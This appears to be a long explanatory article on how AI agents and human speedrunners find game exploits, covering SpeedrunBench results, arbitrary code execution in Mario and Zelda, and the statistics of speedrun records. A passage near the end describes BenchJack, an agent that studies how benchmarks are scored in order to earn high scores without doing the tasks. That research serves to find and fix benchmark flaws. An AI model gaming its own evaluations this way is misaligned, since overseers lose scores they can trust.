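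| Model | From scratch | From the slow run | From the slow run, with up to 200 trials per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

Every agent that started with the slow run and got one replay per turn stayed within 12% of it. Five of the six models finished 3.8 to 4.9 times as fast when they started from scratch. The sixth, GLM 5.2, couldn't finish the level without a run to copy.

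Individual results are uncertain. Fujinuma and colleagues first reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash never finished the level from scratch, but the October version of their paper says it finished in 1,951 frames. Both versions, however, show a large gap between the two starting conditions. The gap also appears, less strongly, in *Super Mario Land*, where four models finished the first level in 2,835 to 4,113 frames from scratch and in 5,385 to 5,896 frames when they started from a person's slow run of 6,017 frames.

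The agents had trouble improving runs in longer games. None of them cut the *Pokémon* run by more than 1%, even though Claude Opus 5 had blacked out twice in that run. The best agent cut a 105,400-frame *Tuxemon* run by 6.9%, but four of the ten models never submitted a run that reached the gym. In *Civilization I*, where the goal was just to reach turn 10, no model saved any time.

SpeedrunBench doesn't include newer, stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so the best agents may already be closer to the records.

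### Why a slow route holds an agent back

Fujinuma and colleagues think that an agent that starts with a working run makes small changes to it and so keeps its route. An agent that starts from scratch has no route to keep. As in the brute-force searches, an early change to a run affects everything after it. If an agent removes a long detour, the character reaches the next enemy at a different time, and the old inputs may walk it into the enemy. The agent then has to rewrite the rest of the run before the change saves any time. Saving a few frames at the end is much safer.

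More trials make it practical for an agent to try larger changes, which rarely work. Suppose one in 1,000 attempts at a large change produces a working, faster run. An agent with 200 attempts has about an 18% chance of finding one. With 200 trials in each of 200 turns, it has 40,000 attempts and is almost certain to find one.

That fits the last column of the table. All four models with extra trials improved on the slow run, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record, about two seconds behind. But most of the gain came from undoing the harm of a bad start. When the models started from scratch without extra trials, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was only 71 frames slower than this, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly faster than it was with the extra trials.

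In *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after about 220,000 trials over 114 hours, or one every two seconds. The normal limits of 200 turns with 200 trials each would allow only 40,000, and the earlier version of the paper describes the number of trials per turn as unlimited. The result shows what an agent can do with fast feedback on a very large number of trials, and isn't directly comparable with results under the normal limits.

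A starting run can also be useful. It let GLM 5.2 finish the *SuperTux* level, and it gave agents in *Astray* something to work with when they couldn't access the game. GPT-5.6 Sol's maze run from scratch without that access took 2,338 frames, while the starting run supplied in the other setting took 1,697. The human demonstrations in the CCPT study helped agents reach bugs near the intended route, but a studio looking for a completely different route should also run some agents without a demonstration.

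### Faster runs and new exploits

Fujinuma and colleagues also tested whether an agent could improve a run that was already very good. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol an 18,834-frame tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* that Bisqwit had published in 2003. After 200 turns, the model had cut three frames, or a twentieth of a second. Faster runs had long since replaced this one on TASVideos, so the model did not set a record.

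The saving probably came from the last level, because the game can move on from earlier levels only at 21-frame intervals. In a separate test, merging two very good runs produced a run 26 frames faster than the faster of the two. This suggests that starting with several runs can be better than starting with one, since an agent can combine the strongest parts of each.

Neither result involved a new glitch, and Fujinuma and colleagues report none in the other games. In *Mario Kart 64*, the human record on the track relies on a known exploit, a shortcut that skips most of it, but every agent drove the normal way. No agent finished the race from scratch, so all the results came from agents that already had a working run. They could save time by taking corners better, but not enough to make up for driving the part of the track that the record holder skips.

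More trials would help only if they gave the agents a realistic chance of trying the shortcut. If only one attempt in a billion produces the exact sequence of inputs a trick needs, 40,000 attempts have a 0.004% chance of finding it. The agents would need a score that rewards partial progress, and as with the noseboost, designing one usually requires someone who already knows the trick.

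## How can controller inputs make a game run arbitrary code?

Old consoles store a game's instructions and its data as numbers, and the processor doesn't distinguish between them. In arbitrary code execution (ACE), the player uses ordinary moves to put chosen numbers into memory, then triggers a bug that makes the processor run those numbers as instructions. Speedrunners usually use these instructions to start the game's ending, but the same method can produce almost anything the console can do.

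### Numbers that are also instructions

Memory is a long row of bytes. Each byte has a numbered address and holds a number from 0 to 255. The processor reads a byte, carries out the instruction with that number, and moves on to the next.

On the NES, for example, instruction 96 tells the processor to go back to where it came from. When a player of *Super Mario Bros.: The Lost Levels* has collected 96 coins, the game stores the number 96 in memory. Normally the processor never reads the coin count as an instruction, but *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) describes a trick that makes it read a count of exactly 96 coins as the return instruction.

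Buttons work the same way. The game stores each controller's buttons as one number, where A adds 128, B 64, Select 32, Start 16, Up 8, Down 4, Left 2 and Right 1. Holding B and Select gives 64 + 32 = 96, which is the return instruction again.

The player also needs a bug that sends the processor to these numbers. Often the bug makes the game read past the end of a list of routine addresses. If the list has addresses for four kinds of movement and the game looks up the 133rd, it treats whatever number is stored at that position as an address and jumps to it. The game may look up the wrong entry because an earlier bug wrote a number outside its proper area.

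A glitch can start a game's credits by changing a number in memory, without making the processor run any instructions from the player. TASVideos' *NEW CREDITS WARP WITHOUT ACE FOUND BY AMARATICANDO* describes one in *Super Mario World* that writes directly to the byte recording which mode the game is in.

### The Super Mario World credits warp

In January 2015, SethBling finished *Super Mario World* on a real SNES in 5:59.6 by making the game run object positions as code. According to Hackaday (2015), Jeffw356 had found the method on an emulator. It works like this:

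1. In an early level, the player moves shells and other objects to exact places. The game keeps their horizontal positions in a table, so the player is filling that table with chosen numbers. bram.us' *Super Mario World “Credits Warp”* (2015) mentions a switch that has to be in the right place to the pixel.
2. Mario's dinosaur, Yoshi, starts to eat a coin, and Mario grabs the same coin at that moment. The game still records that Yoshi has something in his mouth, but the slot for that object is now empty.
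3. An enemy called a Chargin' Chuck appears and takes the empty slot, so the game treats the Chuck as the thing in Yoshi's mouth.
4. Yoshi swallows it. The game's data marks the Chuck as a power-up, which normally makes no difference because another mark says that Yoshi can't eat it. The programmers never wrote a power-up routine for it, so the game looks up a wrong address and jumps there.
5. The processor ends up in the table of positions and reads it as instructions. freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015) explains that these change the game mode from 20, which means playing a level, to 28, which is partway through the credits.

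Tool-assisted runs use buttons instead of shells. In *SNES Super Mario World "game end glitch" in 00:41.68* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019), the wrong address belongs to no memory chip. When the SNES processor reads from such an address, it gets whatever number was last on its wires, an effect known as open bus. Here that number is 1, which the processor carries out as an instruction. Doing so leaves 23 on the wires, and instruction 23 happens to use the player's button presses as an address and fetch the number stored there. The player can therefore choose what the processor reads next.

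After running hundreds of meaningless instructions, the processor reaches the place where the console keeps its raw controller readings and runs them as code. Three frames of button presses are enough to start the credits. A two-frame version worked on an emulator but failed on a real console.

Kotaku Australia reports that SethBling later did a much faster version than his first, finishing the game in under 55 seconds with four controllers plugged in.

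The instructions can do more than lead to the credits. Fortune (2016) describes how SethBling used glitches to put 331 bytes of instructions into memory and turn *Super Mario World* into the phone game *Flappy Bird*.

### An accidental crash in The Lost Levels

On 13 March 2025, *The Lost Levels* crashed in its last level, 8-4, while LuigiSidekick was playing it on a Nintendo Switch. LuigiSidekick posted a clip on Twitter. According to The Gold Split's *Mario's Next ACE*, LuigiSidekick wasn't involved in speedrunning, and speedrunners didn't notice the clip for two weeks. On 28 March, Simplistic6502 came across it, reproduced the crash in an emulator and worked out the cause.

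The game has six slots for enemies and similar objects. A long firebar, a rotating chain of fire, needs two of them. If only one is free, the program searches past the end of the list and records the other half in the first byte that holds a zero. The first time this happens, it fills a byte that the game never uses, so nothing goes wrong. The next time, that byte is no longer zero, so the search continues into the list of enemy types. A green Koopa is type 0, so the program can overwrite a Koopa's type with 132.

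No enemy has type 132. When the game looks for its routine, it reads past the end of another list and jumps to an address three bytes before the controller readings. threecreepio found a way to turn this into a warp to the ending:

1. Controller 2 holds B and Select, which make the return instruction, 96. The processor visits the wrong address, returns safely, and the game carries on.
2. Mario throws two fireballs, timed so that their horizontal positions will be 129 and 170.
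3. The firebar hits Mario. Taking damage changes a timer stored just before the controller readings, and the processor now reads the buttons on controller 1 as well.
4. The buttons change to 108 on controller 1 (B, Select, Up and Down) and 141 on controller 2 (A, Up, Down and Right). Instruction 108 means "jump to the address stored at", and 141 is where the game keeps the fireball positions.
5. The processor combines the two positions into one address, 170 × 256 + 129 = 43,649. This is in the routine for touching the axe at the end of a castle, which starts the ending.

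On 29 March, the speedrunner Kosmic posted a clip of threecreepio's warp and called it "The Biggest 2D Mario speedrun discovery in years", according to GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip*. web2000, also known as alexyweb, made the first full tool-assisted run, and the team submitted it to TASVideos on 1 April. threecreepio, LeKukie and Niftski then worked out a version that a person could perform. The Gold Split reports that Niftski was the first to use it in a full run and beat Niftski's own world record by more than 12 seconds.

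The trick saves little time because 8-4 is the only known place in the game where it works. *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668*, a February run by HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026), is 19.25 seconds faster than the best tool-assisted run without ACE, which counts as a separate category. *FDS All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros. "game end glitch" in 05:09.690*, by 8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues (2025), shows that the same bug also works in a promotional version of *Super Mario Bros.* from 1986.

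### Forty years later, the original game

The original *Super Mario Bros.* contains the same programming error. But in April 2025, alexyweb and colleagues wrote that none of its levels let a player create the corrupted enemy. threecreepio was also confident that ACE was impossible in the game, and began investigating mainly to check. The search took about a year, and the team's notes on TASVideos describe many approaches that failed.

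threecreepio concentrated on the version for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on that loads games from disk. Its "minus world", a glitched underwater level, uses some of the game's program as a list of enemies and so contains many Bowsers. Like a long firebar, Bowser takes up two slots. From April to October, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies the level would produce, but could never fill the slots at the right moment. A Goomba in the right place could have filled the last slot, but it walked the wrong way, and enemies underwater don't turn round when they collide.

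On Christmas Day 2025, threecreepio, Lain, Simplistic6502 and Kosmic set up a group chat to work on the problem. While going over the failed attempts with Kosmic, threecreepio realised that Goombas become Buzzy Beetles once the player has finished the game. A Buzzy Beetle turns to face the player when it lands, so Mario could stand on the right and lead it towards Bowser.

That made the overflow possible, but there was no green Koopa to corrupt. The program instead wrote 132 over the number that records whether Mario is standing, jumping or climbing. This made the processor jump to the addresses that control the console's picture chip, which aren't ordinary memory and give unreliable readings. Most of the team thought the jump was useless, but OnehundredthCoin had just been studying how the chip responds to reads.

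OnehundredthCoin worked out that the processor would read the height of a nearby squid, a Blooper, three times in a row. The player can control that height. OnehundredthCoin tested all 256 possible values and found about 20 that made a potentially useful change, and threecreepio checked what each would do to the game. None gave them what they needed until Simplistic6502 suggested playing as Luigi, which shifts some of the changes along by one byte.

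With Luigi and a Blooper at height 156, the processor reads 156, 156, 156. The first is an instruction to store a number, and the other two give the address, 156 × 256 + 156 = 40,092. The console adds 0 for Mario or 1 for Luigi, so it stores the number at 40,093. On the disk version, this byte is part of the game's program, in the routine that handles power-ups. The console can overwrite it because the disk version runs from writable memory, unlike a cartridge, whose program is read-only.

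The new number, 8, makes the processor add an item to its list of return addresses. The player then resets the console, starts in level 3-1 and hits a block that contains a mushroom. When the mushroom finishes rising, the power-up routine ends, and the processor takes the wrong item from the list and returns to an address 22 bytes before the controller readings.

Simplistic6502 wrote the instructions that end the game, one per frame for twelve frames. The game stores world 3 as a 2 and world 8 as a 7. The button presses turn the 2 into a 7 by adding one, doubling the result and adding one again. They also double the game mode from 1 to 2, which starts the ending. HappyLee saved two frames from these instructions by adjusting the positions of Mario and a shell, and redid the minus-world part of the run.

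Kosmic played the finished run back successfully on a real console at least three times, but playback doesn't always work. The processor and picture chip start up in one of four alignments, apparently at random, and in one of them the processor reads a different number from the Blooper. Other timing differences lower the odds of success further, and consoles with an early version of the chip can't run it at all.

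The run is slower than normal play because the player must finish the game once through the minus world before starting the trick. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* gives the shortest route as 5 minutes 15 seconds. Kotaku reports that Kosmic told Polygon the point was mainly the achievement of solving it. Kosmic also said in that interview, quoted in Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible*, that players could now visit "any world or level you want".

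According to TASVideos, OnehundredthCoin had already achieved ACE in the cartridge version of *Super Mario Bros.* by swapping cartridges during play and using *Super Mario Bros. 3* to write the instructions. The 2026 run needs only the original game.

### Changing buttons thousands of times a second

Some games allow arbitrary code execution from the title screen if the buttons change fast enough. The NES has a hardware fault that can make it misread a controller while it plays certain sounds. *Super Mario Bros. 3* works around this by reading the controller repeatedly until two readings in a row match. If the buttons change between every reading, they never match, and the game keeps reading.

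Each extra reading takes 124 microseconds, so the buttons have to change about 8,000 times a second, as Masterjun and ais523 explain in their notes on a run that finishes the game in 0.78 seconds. Another routine interrupts at a fixed time late in every frame, by which point the game should have switched to a different part of the cartridge. If the extra readings keep it from switching in time, the processor jumps into the middle of the wrong code. After a series of further errors, the processor reaches the start of working memory. This is mostly zeros, which it can pass through safely until it comes to the stored button presses.

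The run by OnehundredthCoin (2021), in *NES Super Mario Bros. 3 "game end glitch" in 00:00.32*, ends with the numbers 32, 90 and 184, which together form the instruction "jump to the credits". The game stores the buttons a player has just pressed separately from all the buttons the player is holding. Player 1 holds B, Start, Up and Left, which makes 90. Player 2 is already holding A, Start and Up, then adds Select, which makes 32 for the new press and 184 for all the held buttons. The game ignores Up and Down together, or Left and Right together, so only 144 of the 256 possible values are available. OnehundredthCoin later cut the time to 0.22 seconds, according to TASVideos' *Goals for Super Mario Bros. 3*.

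An early version of this trick appeared at a charity event in 2016. Engadget's *How to beat 'Super Mario Bros. 3' in two seconds flat* (2016) describes a robot that beat the game by pressing buttons up to 6,000 times a second. But Masterjun and ais523 point out that the run didn't really finish. It softlocked after reaching the scene with the princess because one number in memory was wrong. Correcting that number took months of work.

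More recently, dillthepill08 used very rapid input to warp from the first room to the final one in the Western version of *Super Mario Bros. 2*. TASVideos (2026) published the run in July.

No person can press buttons this fast. A testing agent that chooses one set of buttons per frame can't either, so a studio could run one for years without triggering this bug. The makers of tool-assisted runs needed a special version of an emulator, written by Alyosha, that accepts new buttons each time the game reads the controller.

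### What ACE means for testing

Once a player can run code, the game is no longer limited to its intended behaviours. threecreepio demonstrated this with a set of tools for the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* The player first uses button presses to write a very short program. That program stops the game, reads controller 1 once per frame and stores each reading as a number. When it has stored enough numbers, it runs them as a new program, which can load any level or a different game.

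With this much control, a player can put any numbers into the console's writable memory, including combinations the designers never planned for. Even if a tester had proved that players must pass through world 8 to get from world 3 to the ending, the proof would not hold for a player who can change the world number directly.

A studio can catch the error that makes these exploits possible without predicting how players would use it. In *The Lost Levels*, the first misplaced half of a firebar has no effect a player would notice, so a crash checker would miss it, but a rule that objects must stay within their six slots would catch it immediately. A rule that Yoshi's mouth may hold only things he can eat would catch the Chargin' Chuck before Yoshi swallowed it.

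Many modern systems can mark memory as data only, so that the processor won't run it as code. This would block a direct jump into a table of shell positions, but not a glitch like Amaraticando's, which only changes a number that the game already uses.

Testers also have reason to investigate crashes that seem harmless, because a crash can mean that the processor has jumped to a wrong address, and a player may be able to control what is stored there. LuigiSidekick's game crashed as Mario fell into lava, when the player was about to lose a life anyway, so a studio might have given that bug a low priority.

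## Why do players still find exploits after decades, and why do agents miss them?

Players are still finding major exploits in games from the 1990s, partly because they can combine each new trick with the old ones and partly because their tools for studying the games keep improving. Agents that only play a game rarely find such exploits because the early steps usually earn no reward and may change nothing on the screen. Models that read a program's code have recently done better.

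### Finds in two heavily played games

The table shows how the fastest time for *Ocarina of Time* fell as players found new glitches. Most of the table comes from Ray's *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in ‘Ocarina of Time’*. The last row also draws on Kotaku Australia and Scott's *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes* (2024).

| Date of find | What players could do | Fastest times |
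|---|---|---|
| Before 2006 | Play quickly with almost no glitches | From seven hours to about five |
| 2006 | Reach adult-only areas as a child and fight only five bosses | Under 3:30, later under 3 hours |
| April 2007 | Use a bottle to overwrite other items and skip the later dungeons | About 1:20 by late 2008 |
| 2008 | Get through the Door of Time and skip the first three dungeons | 54:02 by early 2012 |
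| February 2012 | Warp from a dungeon to the credits | 46:52 |
| Spring 2012 | Warp from the first dungeon to the final battle | 34:59 in April 2012 |
| 2015 | Get a bottle without doing the quest for it | 17:04 by September 2018 |
| October 2019 | Corrupt memory with a carried object | 12:59 at first, 3:51 by February 2024 |

The fastest time fell by a factor of more than 100, partly because players found new exploits. Early times were also slower because Twin Galaxies, which kept the records then, banned glitches that players already knew about. Players got better too, and switching to the Japanese version saved minutes because its text is quicker to skip.

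*Super Mario 64* came out in 1996, and players are still finding new tricks in it. After 27 years, a player collected an "impossible" extra life in a tool-assisted run, according to GameSpot's *Super Mario 64 Speedrunner Collects "Impossible 1-Up" 27 Years After Launch*. After almost 28 years, another player opened a door from a side that nobody had managed to open it from before.

In November 2025, Crackhex and FramePerfection found the "crackslide", which gets Mario through a door that normally requires 30 stars. They demonstrated it with emulator tools, and haribo39 repeated it by hand within minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *New speedrun discovery "will change Super Mario 64 forever"*. The crackslide replaces one of the hardest tricks in the game, but it is slightly slower, so the best players may not need it.

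### How quickly records fall

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 world records in 25 speedrun categories. They took every category of the 100 most popular games on Speedrun.com that had at least 50 records by October 2022. If R_t is the record after t records, their model is

log log(R_t ÷ R_{t+1}) = α + β·log t + ε

ε is random variation. Without it, the improvement from one record to the next is roughly a constant times t^β, a power law. A fit to the first 50 records in each category gives an average β of −0.93. In a typical category, the first improvement saves about 8% (eight minutes of a 100-minute run), the tenth about 1% (one minute) and the fiftieth about 0.2% (13 seconds).

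A recent *Super Mario 64* record fits this pattern. In July 2026, Suigi finished the 16-star category in 14:32, three seconds faster than Suigi's own 2023 record, according to Nintendo Wire's *Super Mario 64 speedrunner beats own 16-star world record* (2026). The improvement was about 0.3%.

Individual records can still differ greatly from the curve. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one in 50 improvements is ten times the recent size. They calculated this for records on machine-learning benchmarks, but speedrun records vary randomly by about as much. Lasting changes of pace are rarer. Only a few of the 25 categories ever switched from slow progress to fast, and none appeared to do so twice.

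The model predicted the sizes of improvements a little better than a forecast of no improvement did. Its typical error was 3.20%, compared with 3.33% for that forecast. Much of the error comes from a few very large improvements, which no model predicted well. In *Ocarina of Time*, the 2019 memory glitch cut the any% record by 19%, from 16:58 to 13:48, and the player who set that record soon lowered it to 12:59.

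Records are an imperfect measure of discovery. A reader of *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, an earlier study by Sevilla, points out that human records also depend on how well people perform the tricks, and suggests studying tool-assisted runs instead. The crackslide could attract many new players without changing the best times. Communities also often split a category after a major discovery, which can hide the resulting improvement from anyone who follows only one of the categories.

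In Erdil and Sevilla's data, the waits between records stay about the same or grow slowly. This rules out the possibility that players simply keep making attempts at a steady rate, with times drawn at random from the same range. If they did, a record in the top 10% of attempts would take about ten more attempts to beat, and one in the top 5% would take about 20. On average, each wait would be about 2.7 times as long as the last, so if the first was a week, the eleventh would be more than 400 years. The much slower growth in the data suggests that more people are playing, that they are improving, or that they are finding new tricks, but the records alone don't show how much each contributes.

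### Accidents, theories and combinations

Many deep glitches start with an accident that nobody understands. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) notes that players often find a glitch long before they find a use for it.

Players took 15 years to put together a route they call Ganonfloor. In 2009, Glitches0and0stuff found a way to load copies of a room in *Ocarina of Time* on top of each other. In 2017, Daniel Baamonde was experimenting with this in a cave when the game crashed at one spot. Scott reports that the crash puzzled the community for years.

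In 2024, Natalyahasdied worked out that the copies contained so many solid objects that their data overflowed into the data for the room's floors and walls, which could turn part of the floor into an exit. MrCheeze then identified the number of every exit in the game, and one of the exits players could create led to the final castle. The record in the category that uses this route fell from 12:57 to 10:53 in just over five weeks.

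Players also find exploits by working out what ought to be possible. After the first warp glitch in 2012, they knew it moved Link to a different entry in the game's numbered list of areas. They looked through the list and saw that the entry after the first dungeon was the collapse of the final castle, so they knew which warp to try before anyone had done it.

Players had to combine two tricks to open the *Super Mario 64* door. GamesRadar+'s *It took almost 28 years* explains that they already knew how to make a penguin push Mario through the wall beside the door. But he always fell, and the door opens only if he is walking. Alexpalix1 found that if Mario finishes turning round in mid-air, the game treats him as walking for one frame, which lets him open the door after the penguin's push. This saves no time, so it would not have counted as an improvement in a search for faster runs.

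The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tricks. A game with 100 known tricks has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the next trick adds 100 new pairs. Most combinations do nothing useful, but players need only a few that work. Even an old and famous game may also be largely unexplored.

In late September or early October 2025, Kosmic showed hidden levels in *The Lost Levels*, about four decades after its release. Players reach the Minus World in the original *Super Mario Bros.* by slipping through a wall and taking the wrong pipe. Glagowski explains that Kosmic used a similar method in *The Lost Levels* to restart a world while keeping the level number. The flagpole at the end of each level still added one to that number, so Kosmic passed World B's castle and reached level B-5. After several more loops, Kosmic reached B-M (the game uses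 letters after 9), where the game broke down.

Most of these levels reuse layouts from elsewhere in the game, but nobody was known to have got so far in them before. NE_Brian (2025) reports in *Super Mario Bros.: The Lost Levels Minus World levels found* that Kosmic suggests people were less interested in this game than in the original, and that the trick comes late, is technical and is hard to do consistently.

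### How a carried rock can rewrite the game

The 2019 glitch in *Ocarina of Time* is called stale reference manipulation (SRM). Programmers call this kind of error "use after free", because the program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. It works like this:

1. Link picks up a rock, and the game stores the address of the rock's data. While he carries it, the game keeps writing his position and angle to that address so that the rock moves with him.
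2. The player turns the camera away. The game stops updating the rock to save work.
3. Link walks into another area. The game removes the rock from memory but keeps its old address.
4. The game loads something else into the same place. Link now seems to be carrying nothing, but the game still writes his position or angle there.

ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Overview* describes three levels of effect. At the first, the player changes an object's data, such as the contents of a treasure chest. At the second, the player changes which of the game's own routines an object uses. At the third, the player changes the game's instructions or supplies new ones, which is arbitrary code execution.

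Players had seen related behaviour as early as 2007, according to notes on TASVideos. In October 2019, Glitches0and0stuff noticed that if the boomerang was carrying an object when Link changed rooms, it could end up carrying a door instead. By then players had much better tools for inspecting the game's memory, so they could find out why. Within two weeks, Glitches0and0stuff had used the glitch to change a chest's contents. Two weeks after that, players had achieved ACE, and a month later they could run any program they liked.

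A tool-assisted run on TASVideos uses SRM to finish the game in 6:37, more than 13 minutes faster than the site's previous submission. In the starting village, Link collects certain gems that don't come back, which frees memory. He then walks back and forth between the village and the clearing outside the first dungeon. On some crossings he charges a sword attack, and on some the camera faces a particular villager. These choices change which things the game loads and where in memory it puts them.

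Link picks up a rock, carries it out of the village so that the game unloads it, and comes back. When he drops it, the angle he is facing overwrites part of an instruction. The processor then jumps to two other angles stored in Link's data, which together make an instruction to jump to the controller readings, where six frames of button presses start the credits.

The game's cartridge contains an unused spaceship from *Star Fox 64*, which players could previously activate only with a cheat device. TechSpot reports that the speedrunner ZFG used SRM to make it appear on an unmodified console and cartridge.

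### Why random tries aren't enough

Saving progress helped in the earlier example of five ledges, and it matters far more when each step is harder. Suppose an exploit needs five steps in a row, and an agent acting at random gets each step right once in 1,000 tries. If the agent restarts after every failure, it needs about 10¹⁵ tries. If it can recognise each successful step and continue from a savestate, it needs about 1,000 tries per step, or 5,000 in total. At 30,000 tries a second, the first search would take about 1,000 years and the second about a sixth of a second.

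If the agent can't tell that the second step has worked, it has to get the second and third steps right together, which takes about a million tries and raises the total from 5,000 to about 1,003,000. Saving every result doesn't solve the problem, because if each step has 1,000 possible results, the agent has a million savestates after two steps and 10¹⁵ after five.

The SRM run shows how unlikely it can be to find an exploit by chance. The game stores each of Link's angles as one of 65,536 values. The two angles that form an instruction must each have one exact value, and Link's angle when he drops the rock must be one of 44 values, a range of about a quarter of a degree. Three random angles would all be right about once in 6.4 trillion tries. The run's makers could set each angle separately because they had worked out which values they needed.

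An agent would have to learn that each part of the setup was worth doing. A reward for getting closer to the end of the game gives it nothing for walking back and forth between the village and the clearing. A curiosity reward based on position shrinks with each crossing, even though the crossings change how memory is arranged. An agent that sees only the screen or Link's position can't distinguish a useful arrangement from a useless one.

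The agent's oracle might also miss the bug. When the boomerang came back with a door, the game didn't crash or get stuck, so an oracle that checks only for those two faults would have reported nothing. A rule that Link and his boomerang can carry only objects that are still in memory would have caught the bug.

### Inputs and time

Researchers often remove the inputs that an exploit needs. Cook and colleagues cite *Resident Evil 7*, where speedrunners repeatedly open the graphics menu to change the frame rate limit. They know of no game-playing agent that can change a game's settings. An agent in a well-known Mario competition could choose an input only 25 times a second, while the original game runs at about 60 frames a second, so it couldn't have performed tricks that need an input on one exact frame. Having the agent check every frame is an easy fix, but it makes the agent slower to run.

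Agents also get much less time than a popular game's players. If a million people each play for 50 hours, that adds up to 50 million hours. Capcom's agents, at 30,000 hours a month, would need about 139 years to match that. The tools in the GBGallery comparison had 12 hours per run.

Speed alone wouldn't close this gap. The EA setup that matched 3,000 human players could play 50 million hours in about two years, but many copies of one agent may keep doing the same things, while players have different habits and aims. Some players also stop playing when they see something strange and spend months trying to explain it, which few testing agents have a reason to do.

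### Few direct comparisons

Few experiments have had people and agents look for unknown exploits in the same game with similar information and time. The hockey study compared its agents with human testers, but used exploits the testers had already found. SpeedrunBench compared models with human records, but measured time rather than the number of glitches found.

Cook and colleagues tried something closer to glitch hunting in a practice version of the platform game *Celeste Classic*. Spikes in this game kill a player only if the player is moving towards them, so a player can jump up through the spikes, touch the floor beneath them and jump again. The researchers had a program try random inputs on every fifth frame in a small test level, and it soon rediscovered this trick.

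The researchers chose a level where the trick was useful and a score that recognised success. They point out that rediscovering a glitch isn't the same as hunting for a new one. To make the program look for another way across, they would have to discourage the known trick, which is hard to define because it works with many different timings. They suggest rewarding only faster solutions or using levels that nobody knows how to finish. A contest based on known glitches might not show whether an agent can find a new kind.

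*TrackMania* may be an exception. According to Marshall's *AI - The Death of Human Discovery In Speedrunning?*, the Linesight agent found a faster route that people had missed on a ten-year-old track, and beat a record that had stood for six years. However, the agent's reward measured its progress at every step, and a faster route need not involve a bug.

### Agents that read code

An agent that can read a program's code can look for a mistake and work out what would trigger it, instead of finding each step of an exploit by chance. In GBQA, the best model found more bugs when it had the source code and design documents.

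In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the ability to find exploits on AI benchmarks, which, like games, have tasks, rules and a score. Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent study how a benchmark calculates its score, look for weaknesses and then try to get a high score without doing the tasks. It identified 219 flaws across ten benchmarks, and it produced working exploits for all ten and near-perfect scores on nine.

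The researchers then alternated between finding and fixing flaws in four benchmarks that had no fatal design faults. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the benchmarks had no exploitable tasks left after at most three rounds.

BenchJack had advantages that an agent playing *Ocarina of Time* lacks. It could read the code, and the score immediately showed whether an exploit worked. It also had a list of eight kinds of flaw that Wang and colleagues had drawn from past cases. The result shows that such an agent can find many flaws of known kinds, but it doesn't show how many flaws of other kinds the agent would miss.

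Models have also found flaws in ordinary software that people had missed for years. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports that an internal research model found one in EDK II, an open-source project behind most server firmware (the software that starts a machine). Google's AI found the same flaw independently, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) adds that Anthropic's model worked from the source code alone, which anyone could have read during those 18 years. But companies choose which finds to announce, so this success doesn't show what share of old flaws a model would catch.

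Game code can contain the same kinds of mistakes. In July 2026, the network programmer Glenn Fiedler warned game developers to fix security bugs because AI could now find them (Takahashi, 2026, *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*).

A month later, Joseph Thacker (2026) described in *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* asking GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue to look for bugs in *NetHack*, a dungeon game with a long tradition of bug hunting. By Thacker's account, the model took a few hours to find a memory error that let a player crash the game at a chosen moment. Thacker used the crashes to duplicate valuable items and reached first place on a public server's leaderboard for *NetHack* 5.0, with 29.9 million points. The developers fixed the error, then blocked a way around that fix.

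This is a real game exploit, and a model found it much faster than players found SRM. But an experienced player had suspected a problem in the same area a year earlier, and Thacker had given the model a clear goal. *NetHack* 5.0 was also a new version, so this doesn't show that the model found something players had missed for decades.

A fair test of this kind would be hard to run on the original *Ocarina of Time* now, because public websites explain stale reference manipulation (SRM) in detail and a model could know the answer from its training data. The game's remake would be a better test, although a model could still try tricks from the original. Kotzer (2026), in *Speedrunners Are Breaking Ocarina Of Time Remake In Wild Ways*, reported that by 8 November 2026 players were already using new techniques to break the remake's intended order of events. A day later, Grayson (2026), in *Inject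 Ocarina Of Time Remake Speedruns Straight Into My Veins*, quoted a player who said that Link could now finish the Shadow Temple as a child, and that finishing it turns him into an adult.
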